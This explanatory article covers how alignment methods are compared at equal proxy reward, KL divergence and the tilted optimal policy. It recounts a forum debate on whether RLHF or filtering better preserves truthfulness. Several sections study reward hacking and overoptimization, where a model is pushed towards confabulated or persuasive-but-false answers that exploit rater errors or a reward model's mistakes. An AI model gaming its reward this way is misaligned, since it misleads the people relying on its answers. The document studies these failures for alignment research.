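# Comparing alignment training methods at equal proxy reward

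## What does it mean to compare training methods at equal reward?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful, a stage called alignment training. Researchers usually compare methods for this stage by running each one for the same number of training steps, or on the same computing budget, and testing the resulting models. Most of these methods increase a numerical score, called the reward, which stands in for human judgement. In an equal-reward comparison, researchers train a model with each method until it reaches the same reward, then examine what else has changed in the model.

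A *side effect* of training is a change in behaviour or ability that the reward did not target. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, reports that reinforcement learning on one public set of prompts "noticeably degraded other capabilities", including coding. Side effects can also involve style or safety. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, by Janiak, Moska and colleagues, compares four methods on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity, any of which could serve as a side-effect measure when the reward targets something else.

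### Policies and the distance between them

Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject that a language model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens so far, and repeats this to produce a whole response. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses $y$. Researchers call this distribution a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before the alignment step under study.

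The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt the definition is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and experimenters average the result over many prompts. It equals zero only when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

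Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses. The reference policy gives each of them half the time, and after training the model gives the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts the trained policy first, as above, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) puts the original model first, so their figures in nats are not directly comparable.

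Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in practice researchers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (last revised November 2026) describes sampling responses from the trained policy, subtracting each one's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained policy, and averaging the differences. This direction of the KL divergence is large when the trained model often produces text that the reference model would almost never write.

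### The methods

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate good responses. Developers collect prompts with such responses and adjust the model's weights to make the responses more probable. SFT often produces the reference policy for later steps, but it can also be an alternative to the other methods for teaching new behaviour.

The remaining methods learn from preferences. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their picks. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

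$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between two scores predicts an even split, and a gap of one predicts that about 73% of judges will prefer the higher-scoring response. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues shifted each of their reward models so that the initial policy averaged zero. An equal-reward comparison needs the same reward model to score all the methods, and that score is the *proxy reward*. A team does not have to train its own reward model. *Rufus-Air* used an openly available one and collected no new human labels.

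*Reinforcement learning* (RL) puts the reward model to work. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

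where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents SFT, reward modelling and this optimization as the canonical three-stage pipeline, and adds that production teams seldom go through it only once. The penalty itself has become optional. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists recent recipes for tool-using models that leave it out, GLM-5 and the newer Kimi models among them. One can still measure the KL divergence of a model whose training took no account of it.

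*Best-of-n* draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the top one, without changing any weights. It needs extra compute for every query instead of for a training run. The procedure still defines a new distribution over responses, so, as Lambert points out, one can compute its KL divergence and compare it with that of an RL-trained model. Gao and colleagues use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.64 nats for four samples, about 6 for a thousand and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

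*Direct preference methods* do not use a separate reward model. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimization), which keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs and generates no new responses during training. Lambert describes $\beta$ as balancing reward against distance from the reference model, much as it does in RL.

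### Four things to hold equal

Matching on **training steps or compute** shows what each method achieves with the same amount of training. Methods can use different amounts of compute for the same number of steps, though. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that online methods, which sample fresh responses from the model as it trains, tend to need more compute because of the sampling and the extra reward model. A step of DPO on stored data involves no sampling and no separate reward model.

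*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) compares a method called ISOPRO with a version of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, at matched compute. ISOPRO's largest gain was 25.6 percentage points, against 8.5 for GRPO, and its worst regression was 5.6 points, against 10. These figures are useful to someone with a fixed compute budget, but they don't show how much each method would have regressed at an equal gain of, say, 8 points.

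Tang and colleagues compared algorithms at equal **KL divergence** rather than making compute the main factor, and treated KL as a budget for each algorithm. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also treats it as an "optimization budget". The comparison then measures how good a model each algorithm produces for a given amount of movement from the reference model. Controlling for KL goes back to the first paper on RL from human feedback for language models, which, as Lambert recounts, used a controller that adjusted $\beta$ during training to steer each run towards a target KL. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at the same divergence, which made their results easier to compare.

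KL works as a measure of optimization within one method. It is less reliable across methods, because Gao and colleagues found that RL takes far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to degrade it. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially.

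Their alternative was the **proxy reward**, which they chose because it is the quantity being directly optimized. In this equal-reward comparison, the experimenter checks what else has changed in each model by the time it reaches a given score, including whether it has moved further from the reference policy than the score required. RL and best-of-n fit this comparison easily because they already use the reward model. SFT and DPO don't use it, so the experimenter has to score their responses afterwards.

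When answers are right or wrong, researchers can compare methods at equal **task accuracy**, without a learned reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or RL, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks to see how much learning a new skill degraded old ones. They trained dozens of models because the settings affect this trade-off, so a single run of each method could have been misleading. They then compared the best retention of old skills that each method achieved at each level of new-task accuracy, and found that RL retained more. Matching on task accuracy follows the same logic as matching on proxy reward, but an answer key is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

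### One set of numbers, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Methods A and B start from the same reference policy and train against the same reward model. Every hundred steps, the experimenter records the proxy reward and a side-effect score, where lower is better.

| Steps | A: reward | A: side effects | B: reward | B: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
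| 200 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.6 | 8 |

At 300 steps, B looks worse than A, with a side-effect score of 8 against 5. But B looks better when the two are compared at a reward of 1.2. B reaches that reward at step 200 with a score of 4, while A reaches it at step 300 with a score of 5.

Both readings are correct, and they differ because B learns faster. By step 300 B's reward has risen from 1.2 to 1.6, so the bottom row of the table includes side effects that B picked up at rewards A never reached. The 8 in that row should worry a developer who plans to run 300 steps and release the result. A developer who only needs a reward of 1.2 can stop B at step 200 and get fewer side effects than with A, in two thirds of the steps. A claim that B has worse side effects than A therefore needs to specify the point at which the two are compared.

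B may also be faster because its developers chose a larger learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). In that case, the comparison at equal steps partly measures that setting, and halving the rate might reverse the result without any substantive change to the method. A comparison at equal reward is less affected by this, though the learning rate can still influence side effects in other ways.

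The equal-reward comparison covers only the range of rewards where both methods have data. At a reward of 0.9, straight-line interpolation gives B side effects of about 2.5 against A's 3, so B stays ahead there. A has no data at 1.6. Its side effects rose by 1 over one stretch of 0.3 in reward and by 2 over the next, which might suggest that they would pass 8 before A reached 1.6, but three points are too few for a reliable forecast. Comparing the methods at 1.6 would require training A for longer.

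### What the matched score measures

"Equal reward" means an equal measured score, not equal true quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes the *gold reward*, the ideal measure of how good a response is, from the *proxy reward*, an approximation to it such as a model trained on pairwise preferences. Two policies can both reach 1.2 on the proxy while people clearly prefer the answers of one. For example, one might give better explanations while the other has drifted towards long, confident-sounding answers, which Lambert cites as a typical way to score well without being more helpful.

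Developers normally have no gold reward to check against, so Gao and colleagues built an artificial setting that had one. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This let them raise the score from a small model and measure how the large one scored the same responses. The large model's score, the gold reward, rose at first and later fell while the small model's score, the proxy, kept climbing. They call this pattern *overoptimization*. When two methods reach the same proxy reward, one or both may therefore be past the point where gold reward peaks.

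Some proxies also become unreliable under optimization much sooner than others. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares proxies trained to imitate an expert model's judgements. One version learned from the expert's written feedback as well as its scores, and another from the scores alone. In every round, policies overoptimized against the scores-only version within 200 steps of RL, even though each round began with an update that realigned the proxy with the expert. Equal scores on a proxy that is so easily overoptimized are weak evidence that two models are equally good, and an apparent difference in side effects at that score could really be a difference in quality that the proxy did not measure.

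## Is filtering outputs safer than reinforcement learning at the same score?

In December 2022, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, argued about whether a model loses more truthfulness when RL raises its score than when filtering does. The argument began under Buck Shlegeris's (2022) post on RL from human feedback (RLHF), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. One of its questions was whether RLHF is more dangerous than other ways of getting useful outputs from a model, such as writing a careful prompt, or generating 100 outputs and using a second model to pick the best. Shlegeris thought RLHF was no worse and said he had heard no compelling argument against that view.

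Picking the best of 100 is best-of-n. Another kind of filtering discards every response below some threshold score and tries again.

### How training could break a correlation

A commenter who writes as davidad replied that human raters make systematic errors, approving of an impressive-looking confabulation more readily than of "I don't know". davidad added that in ordinary text, the features that impress raters tend to occur alongside the ones they care about, such as coherence and consistency with other facts, and that a model trained to predict text keeps some of that correlation. davidad argued that RL weakens the correlation by pushing the model towards whatever impresses raters, whereas filtering preserves it by only choosing among responses the original model wrote. A response that passes the filter is therefore more likely to have the qualities people thought they were selecting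 for.

davidad called the failure in the third step causal Goodhart. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* divides such collapses into four types. The causal type occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that height goes with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball. The problem goes away if one samples cases where the proxy is already high: a randomly chosen good player probably is tall. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, draw the same line between selecting among existing states and intervening to change them.

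Filtering is clearly selection, but it is less obvious that RL is a harmful kind of intervention. Erik Jenner, another commenter, suggested treating the model's computation as a causal graph and each weight update as an intervention on it. If the model has partly separate mechanisms for producing true outputs and highly rated ones, RL could strengthen the mechanism for high ratings without strengthening the one for truth. Jenner did not expect to find two cleanly separable circuits.

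The term "causal Goodhart" can mislead because Gao and colleagues use it differently from davidad. They treat it as a generalization of *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. In their example, long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are long. The reward model learns to reward length, so selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. Under their definition, filtering is also exposed to causal Goodhart, and the distinction davidad relied on disappears.

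Jenner also gave an example with two normally distributed quantities, a proxy score $X$ and a true value $Y$, that are positively but imperfectly correlated. One way to get a high $X$ is to draw 1,000 pairs and keep the pair with the highest $X$. Another is to change the distribution until a typical single draw has an $X$ that high. Suppose both quantities have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The selected pair then has an average $X$ of about 3.24 and an average $Y$ of half that, 1.62. Moving the mean of $X$ to 3.24 and changing nothing else gives the same average $X$ but leaves the average $Y$ at 0.

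Jenner was unsure what parameter changes RLHF makes in practice, and claimed only that an update can lose the benefit of a correlation in a way that conditioning does not. A KL penalty would discourage an update that moves the mean of $X$ alone. Such an update gives a KL divergence of 7.0 nats from the original distribution. Raising the mean of $Y$ to 1.62 as well lowers the divergence to 5.25 nats, because the resulting pairs look more like the original ones.

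### Why the joint distribution matters

Shlegeris accepted davidad's first two steps and was unsure about the others. He pointed out that RL with a KL penalty, if it fully succeeds, ends at the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. He saw no reason why this reweighting should cause more causal Goodhart than best-of-n. He later clarified that he did not think the two methods produce the same policy, only that nobody can tell which does worse at a given reward without further assumptions about the joint distribution of the overseer's score and the true value.

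A short derivation supports him. Let $m(s)$ be the average true value of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, among those with score $s$. A method that makes responses more or less common purely according to their score leaves $m$ unchanged, because responses with equal scores keep their relative frequencies. The average true value of the new policy is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{true value}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[m(s)]$$

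Filtering and the ideal result of KL-penalized RL both work this way. If $m$ is a straight line, the two have equal average true value whenever they have equal average score. If $m$ is curved, either one can have the higher average true value, depending on how each method spreads its scores.

Shlegeris was not fully satisfied with his own reply because it relied on the KL penalty, which seemed unprincipled to him. Another forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, defends the penalty by treating the reference policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, RL adjusts the model's weights to approximate the updated distribution, while filtering draws samples from a distribution of that kind.

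davidad had not realized that RLHF used a penalty against the original model, and said he now felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". A penalty with almost no weight would not protect the correlation, and one with enormous weight would stop the model responding to feedback at all, so he expected developers to trade helpfulness against protection. Lawrence Chan answered that a filter faces the same trade-off when someone chooses its threshold.

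### Three submodules and one score

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a toy model in which RL does worse than filtering. The language model has three submodules. A tries to produce text that is true and persuasive, B aims only at truth, and C aims only at persuasion. Their outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent draws from normal distributions, and the model combines them with weights that add up to 1. A response's truth $T$ and persuasiveness $P$ are

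$$T = w_A a + w_B b, \qquad P = w_A a + w_C c$$

The trainers can measure only $P$, but they want $T$.

Take weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, variances of 1, and means of 1, 1 and 2, so that C is the best of the three at its job. Before any optimization, average persuasiveness is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1$ and average truth is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. Submodule A contributes to both quantities, so they are correlated, and each extra unit of persuasiveness among the model's responses comes with this much extra truth:

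$$\frac{\text{Cov}(T,P)}{\text{Var}(P)} = \frac{w_A^2 \sigma_A^2}{w_A^2 \sigma_A^2 + w_C^2 \sigma_C^2} = \frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.09} = 0.64$$

Filtering for responses with a persuasiveness of 2 therefore gives an expected truth of $0.7 + 0.64 \times (2 - 1) = 1.34$, nearly double the starting value.

In this model, RL changes the weights on the submodules but not the submodules themselves. Average persuasiveness is $w_A + 2w_C$, which is highest when all the weight is on C. The trained model then has an average persuasiveness of 2, the same level the filter selected for, and a truth score of 0.

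A small change in the mean persuasiveness of C, the untruthful submodule, can reverse that gap. If C's mean is 0.9 instead of 2, A is the more persuasive submodule, and RL puts all the weight on it. Persuasiveness and truth then both average 1, while filtering to the same persuasiveness gives a truth of only 0.91. If C's mean is 1.1, RL puts all the weight on C and truth falls to 0, while filtering to the same persuasiveness of 1.1 gives a truth of 0.94.

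Paul Christiano objected that the result comes from a limit on what the model can represent. Its weights must add up to 1, so under RL one submodule can gain only if another loses. Filtering avoids this limit by drawing many samples and keeping a lucky one. He worried that modelling training this way leads directly to the conclusion that "fine-tuning always trades off truthfulness and persuasion, but conditioning can improve both". He argued that with a KL penalty, only a capability limit can produce such a gap. Without a penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent, and he was not sure which method would do better.

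The calculation supports his claim about the penalized case. Suppose RL could improve the submodules themselves while the weights stay at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Raising A's mean from 1 to 2.6 and C's from 2 to 3.2 brings average persuasiveness to 2 and average truth to 1.34, the same as filtering. These changes also reach a persuasiveness of 2 with the smallest possible KL divergence, 2 nats, so a KL-penalized run with no limits on what it could change would end there.

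Marks agreed that the model's limits mattered, but he pointed to a different limit. He noted that a sum of three fixed normal distributions can never match either the filtered distribution or the KL-penalized optimum, whatever the weights. He did not consider this limit unrealistic, because he doubted that a fine-tuned network could closely approximate its original distribution multiplied by an exponential factor. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* also notes that a Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, generally cannot represent such target distributions. Neither point is enough to determine whether the error in a real network would favour persuasion over truth.

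Marks was more bothered by the assumption that capabilities compete for a fixed budget. If each weight can range from 0 to 1 independently, RL raises the weights of A and C to 1. Persuasiveness rises to 3 and truth to at least 1. The exact truth value depends on B's weight, which doesn't affect the reward. If B stays at 0.3, truth is 1.3, compared with 1.98 for filtering at the same persuasiveness. RL still does worse than filtering, but it now improves truth instead of destroying it.

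Marks also doubted that his example had much to do with the overoptimization seen in RLHF, because best-of-n shows overoptimization too and nothing in his model would cause it there. He valued the example mainly for the idea that RL amplifies a capability according to how much it causes high reward, whereas filtering responds only to correlation with high reward.

### One bad sentence in a million

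Lawrence Chan described a case where KL-penalized RL does badly even if training works perfectly. In the example, the reference policy is equally likely to produce any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, or a single adversarial sentence to which the reward model mistakenly gives 100,000. Keeping only sentences with rewards above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones and the adversarial one, which therefore appears about once in 10,000 outputs. Chan thought it would be very tricky, if not impossible, to set the KL penalty so that RL improves the policy without making it repeat the adversarial sentence over and over.

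With his numbers, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ has to be about 21,700 to hold the adversarial sentence to one output in 10,000. At that strength, a difference of 100 points between ordinary sentences hardly affects their probabilities, so their average reward rises only from 50 to 50.04, compared with 99.5 under the threshold filter.

Two policies with the same average reward can differ greatly in the quality of their ordinary sentences. The filtered policy averages about 109.5, of which 10 points come from rare appearances of the adversarial sentence. KL-penalized RL can reach the same average by producing that sentence about six times in 10,000 and leaving everything else almost unchanged, so its ordinary sentences would be much worse than the filtered policy's. Comparing median rewards or reading a few dozen outputs from each policy would reveal the difference. Capping the reward at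 100 removes the problem, as Chan's mention of clipping implies.

Filtering limits how much more likely any response can become, while the exponential factor does not. Keeping the top 1% of responses can make any one of them at most 100 times as likely as before, and best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. A failure that is rare under the reference policy therefore stays fairly rare, however highly the reward model scores it. Chan cited a 2015 theorem by Taylor on *quantilizers*, which sample from the top fraction of actions in this way. Among all methods with a given limit on how much worse they can do than the original distribution under any possible cost function, quantilizers achieve the highest expected score. He added that KL-penalized RL is optimal for a different worst case, in which the true reward is reasonably close to the proxy. For his adversarial sentence,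 the two are far apart.

### How hard does anyone filter?

The limit weakens as $n$ grows, which leads to Jenner's main challenge to davidad. He doubted that, at the same proxy score, RL could break the correlation while filtering preserved it. Perhaps filtering only seems safer because people almost never filter hard enough to produce answers that raters like as much as a fine-tuned model's.

In Marks's model, the number of samples a filter needs to match RL can grow quickly. With C's mean at 2, a filter reaches an average persuasiveness of 2 with about 27 samples per answer. With C's mean at 5, RL reaches 5 by moving all the weight to C, and only about one response in 3.5 billion from the original model is that persuasive. Chan wrote that RL often finds text with a KL divergence of more than 30 nats from the base model. He took this as equivalent to best-of-n with $e^{30}$ samples, about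 ten trillion, which nobody will ever run. He did not think best-of-$e^{30}$ would be clearly safe either. In his own example, the filter would return the adversarial sentence 63% of the time with a million samples per answer, and almost always with ten million.

Jenner had in mind what Garrabrant calls extremal Goodhart, where the relationship between proxy and goal fails at extreme values. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the proxy and goal are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within a large circle are possible. Among a modest number of draws, the point with the highest proxy value also has a high goal value. With enough draws, selection reaches the edge of the circle, where the point with the highest proxy value has a goal value of zero.

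davidad did not expect the space of possible answers to have that shape. He thought some answers that people approve of most are also among the most useful, even though others are among the least useful. A square fits this picture better than a circle, because a maximum on one side of a square puts no limit on the other. Jenner, who by then accepted that RLHF seemed worse than filtering, was still unsure about the shape. If raters prefer simple answers because they feel more confident judging them, and the simplest appealing answer tends to be false, the most approved answers could be bad ones. Filtering and RL would then both fail, and any difference between them might not matter in practice. Rohin Shah expected conditioning to have the *stronger* extremal problem, because it can raise the score only by sampling more and more extreme outputs, while RL can change how the model produces them.

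Later work on filtering mostly supports Jenner on this point. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a method by how often its responses beat the reference policy's. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal by this measure, provided the reward model ranks most pairs of typical reference responses correctly. Best-of-n still overoptimizes when $n$ is too large, though. The reward model in their theorem can be wrong about rare responses, and a larger $n$ makes best-of-n more likely to select them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its definition of reward hacking on the point where true reward starts to fall.

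*Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, a forum post that followed the dispute, favours a related method, in which a model is trained on text labelled with human ratings and then prompted with a high rating. The post recommends requesting a rating that people regularly achieve, and concedes that the method exploits raters more as the requested rating becomes more extreme. This is sensible advice if a moderate score is acceptable, but it means giving up on matching the score of a strongly optimized RL policy.

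A developer who needs a higher score than filtering can reach might filter the outputs of a more capable model instead. Shlegeris made a similar point about prompting. He expected RLHF to draw out more of a model's ability than prompting would, so a less capable underlying model could reach the same performance, which he considered safer. An equal-reward comparison that starts every method from the same reference policy doesn't account for this.

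### How far the argument goes without data

davidad's conclusion requires RL to end somewhere other than a reweighting of the reference policy by score. The examples from Jenner and Marks prove that this can happen and that it can cost all of the truthfulness filtering would have gained. They do not make it likely, since each assumes the change that does the damage. Chan's example needs no such assumption about training, but it does need a reward model with an enormous error on some response the policy can find. Where neither condition holds and the average true value rises in a straight line with the score, filtering and KL-penalized RL are equally good at equal reward.

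Filtering has one advantage that can be shown without an experiment, which is that it can make any response at most $n$ times more likely. This limit is meaningful for a few dozen samples, but it guarantees almost nothing at the sample counts that might be needed to match a heavily trained policy. The case for filtering at the same score therefore depends on how large $n$ must be to match that policy and how far real RL runs deviate from the ideal reweighting, both of which can be measured.

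## How little can a model change and still reach a given reward?

In the ideal case, filtering and KL-penalized RL both raise or lower each response's probability based only on its score. One such reweighting reaches a given average reward with the smallest possible KL divergence from the reference policy. When methods are compared at equal reward, any KL divergence above this minimum is change that a method didn't need to reach that reward.

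### The tilted policy

Take a single prompt. The problem is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1, have a given average reward, and make $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as small as possible. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here $\lambda$ for the reward and $\mu$ for the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1 - \lambda r(y) - \mu = 0$$

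Solving for $\pi(y)$, and choosing $\mu$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the *tilted policy*:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

As Shlegeris noted, KL-penalized RL aims at the same policy, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows this by rewriting the penalized objective as a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the tilted policy, which is smallest when the two policies match. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

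Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, two with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0, and the target is an average reward of 0.9.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Tilted policy | Another policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 0.5. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^\lambda$ and then rescales all four probabilities to sum to 1, so raising the average reward to 0.9 requires $e^\lambda = 9$, or $\lambda \approx 2.20$. A and B become 1.8 times as likely, and C and D become a fifth as likely. The KL divergence from the reference policy is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or 0.368 nats. A is still four times as likely as B, because tilting multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal rewards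 by the same factor.

Varying $\lambda$ traces the *KL–reward frontier*, the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. In this example, $\lambda = 1$ gives a reward of 0.731 at 0.111 nats, $\lambda = 2$ gives 0.881 at 0.328, and $\lambda = 4$ gives 0.982 at 0.603. The slope of the frontier is $1/\lambda$, so the same gain in reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence as reward rises. Near a reward of 0.9, another 0.01 requires about 0.022 nats. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the reward approaches 1, the probabilities of C and D approach zero, and the KL divergence approaches $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats.

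### Excess KL

The policy in the last column of the table also has an average reward of 0.9, but it usually answers B instead of A. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.117 nats, about three times the minimum.

A short proof shows where the extra comes from. Let $\pi$ be any policy with the same average reward as $\pi_\lambda$. The definition of the tilted policy gives $\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda r - \log Z_\lambda$, so

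$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_\lambda}\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \log Z_\lambda$$

The two policies have the same average reward, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ can be replaced with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$, which turns the last two terms into the KL divergence of the tilted policy itself:

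$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term on the right is the *excess KL*, and the second is the minimum KL for that reward. Excess KL is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ is the tilted policy, so the identity also proves that the tilted policy is the only minimum. In the example, the excess is $0.18 \log(0.18/0.72) + 0.72 \log(0.72/0.18)$, or 0.749 nats, which equals $1.117 - 0.368$.

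The identity comes from information geometry. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treats KL divergence as a counterpart of squared distance and describes the identity as an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. He uses the term *I-projection* for the member of a convex set of distributions that is closest to a given distribution. Here the set contains every policy with an average reward of 0.9, and the tilted policy is the I-projection of the reference policy onto it. Csiszár credits Kullback with the earlier result that a distribution of this exponential form minimizes the divergence. For convex sets in general, he proves only that the left side of the identity is at least as large as the right. Equality holds here because fixing the average reward is a linear constraint.

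Two trained models will rarely have exactly the same reward. Dymetman's version of the identity for unequal rewards adds $\lambda$ times the difference in reward to the right-hand side. If the policy in the last column had a reward of 0.91 instead of 0.90, ignoring the difference would make the excess wrong by about 0.022 nats. Yang and colleagues use the same algebra to show that if a policy's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for its KL, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\lambda\epsilon$. Two methods that both come very near the frontier at the same reward therefore produce similar policies, so their side effects can't differ much.

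The chain rule for KL divergence separates excess KL into two kinds. The first comes from a distribution of scores that differs from the tilted policy's, and the second comes from changes in the relative frequencies of responses with the same score. All of the excess in the table is of the second kind, since the policy in the last column gets a reward of 1 exactly as often as the tilted policy does. Best-of-n can have only the first kind, because it treats equally scored responses alike, while RL can have both. The second kind matters more for side effects, because such changes do not raise the proxy reward and matching on reward cannot detect them.

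### Normally distributed rewards

The frontier has a simple formula when the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of $m + \lambda\sigma^2$. The gain in reward is therefore $\lambda\sigma^2$, and the KL divergence is

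$$K = \frac{(\lambda\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Eliminating $\lambda$ leaves

$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Half a nat of KL raises the average reward by one standard deviation, 2 nats by two and 8 nats by four, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. The first nat adds $1.41\sigma$ and the tenth adds only $0.23\sigma$.

By this formula, the gain of 3.24 standard deviations in Jenner's example requires a KL divergence of at least 5.25 nats. His update that moved only the proxy had a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, so its excess KL was 1.75 nats.

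The same expression is a ceiling for a wider class of rewards. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ if the reference policy's rewards are *sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Formally, the condition is $\log Z_\lambda \le \lambda m + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $\lambda$. Because excess KL cannot be negative, a policy with gain $G$ satisfies $K \ge \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \log Z_\lambda \ge \lambda G - \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Setting $\lambda = G/\sigma^2$ gives $K \ge G^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which rearranges to the ceiling on $G$.

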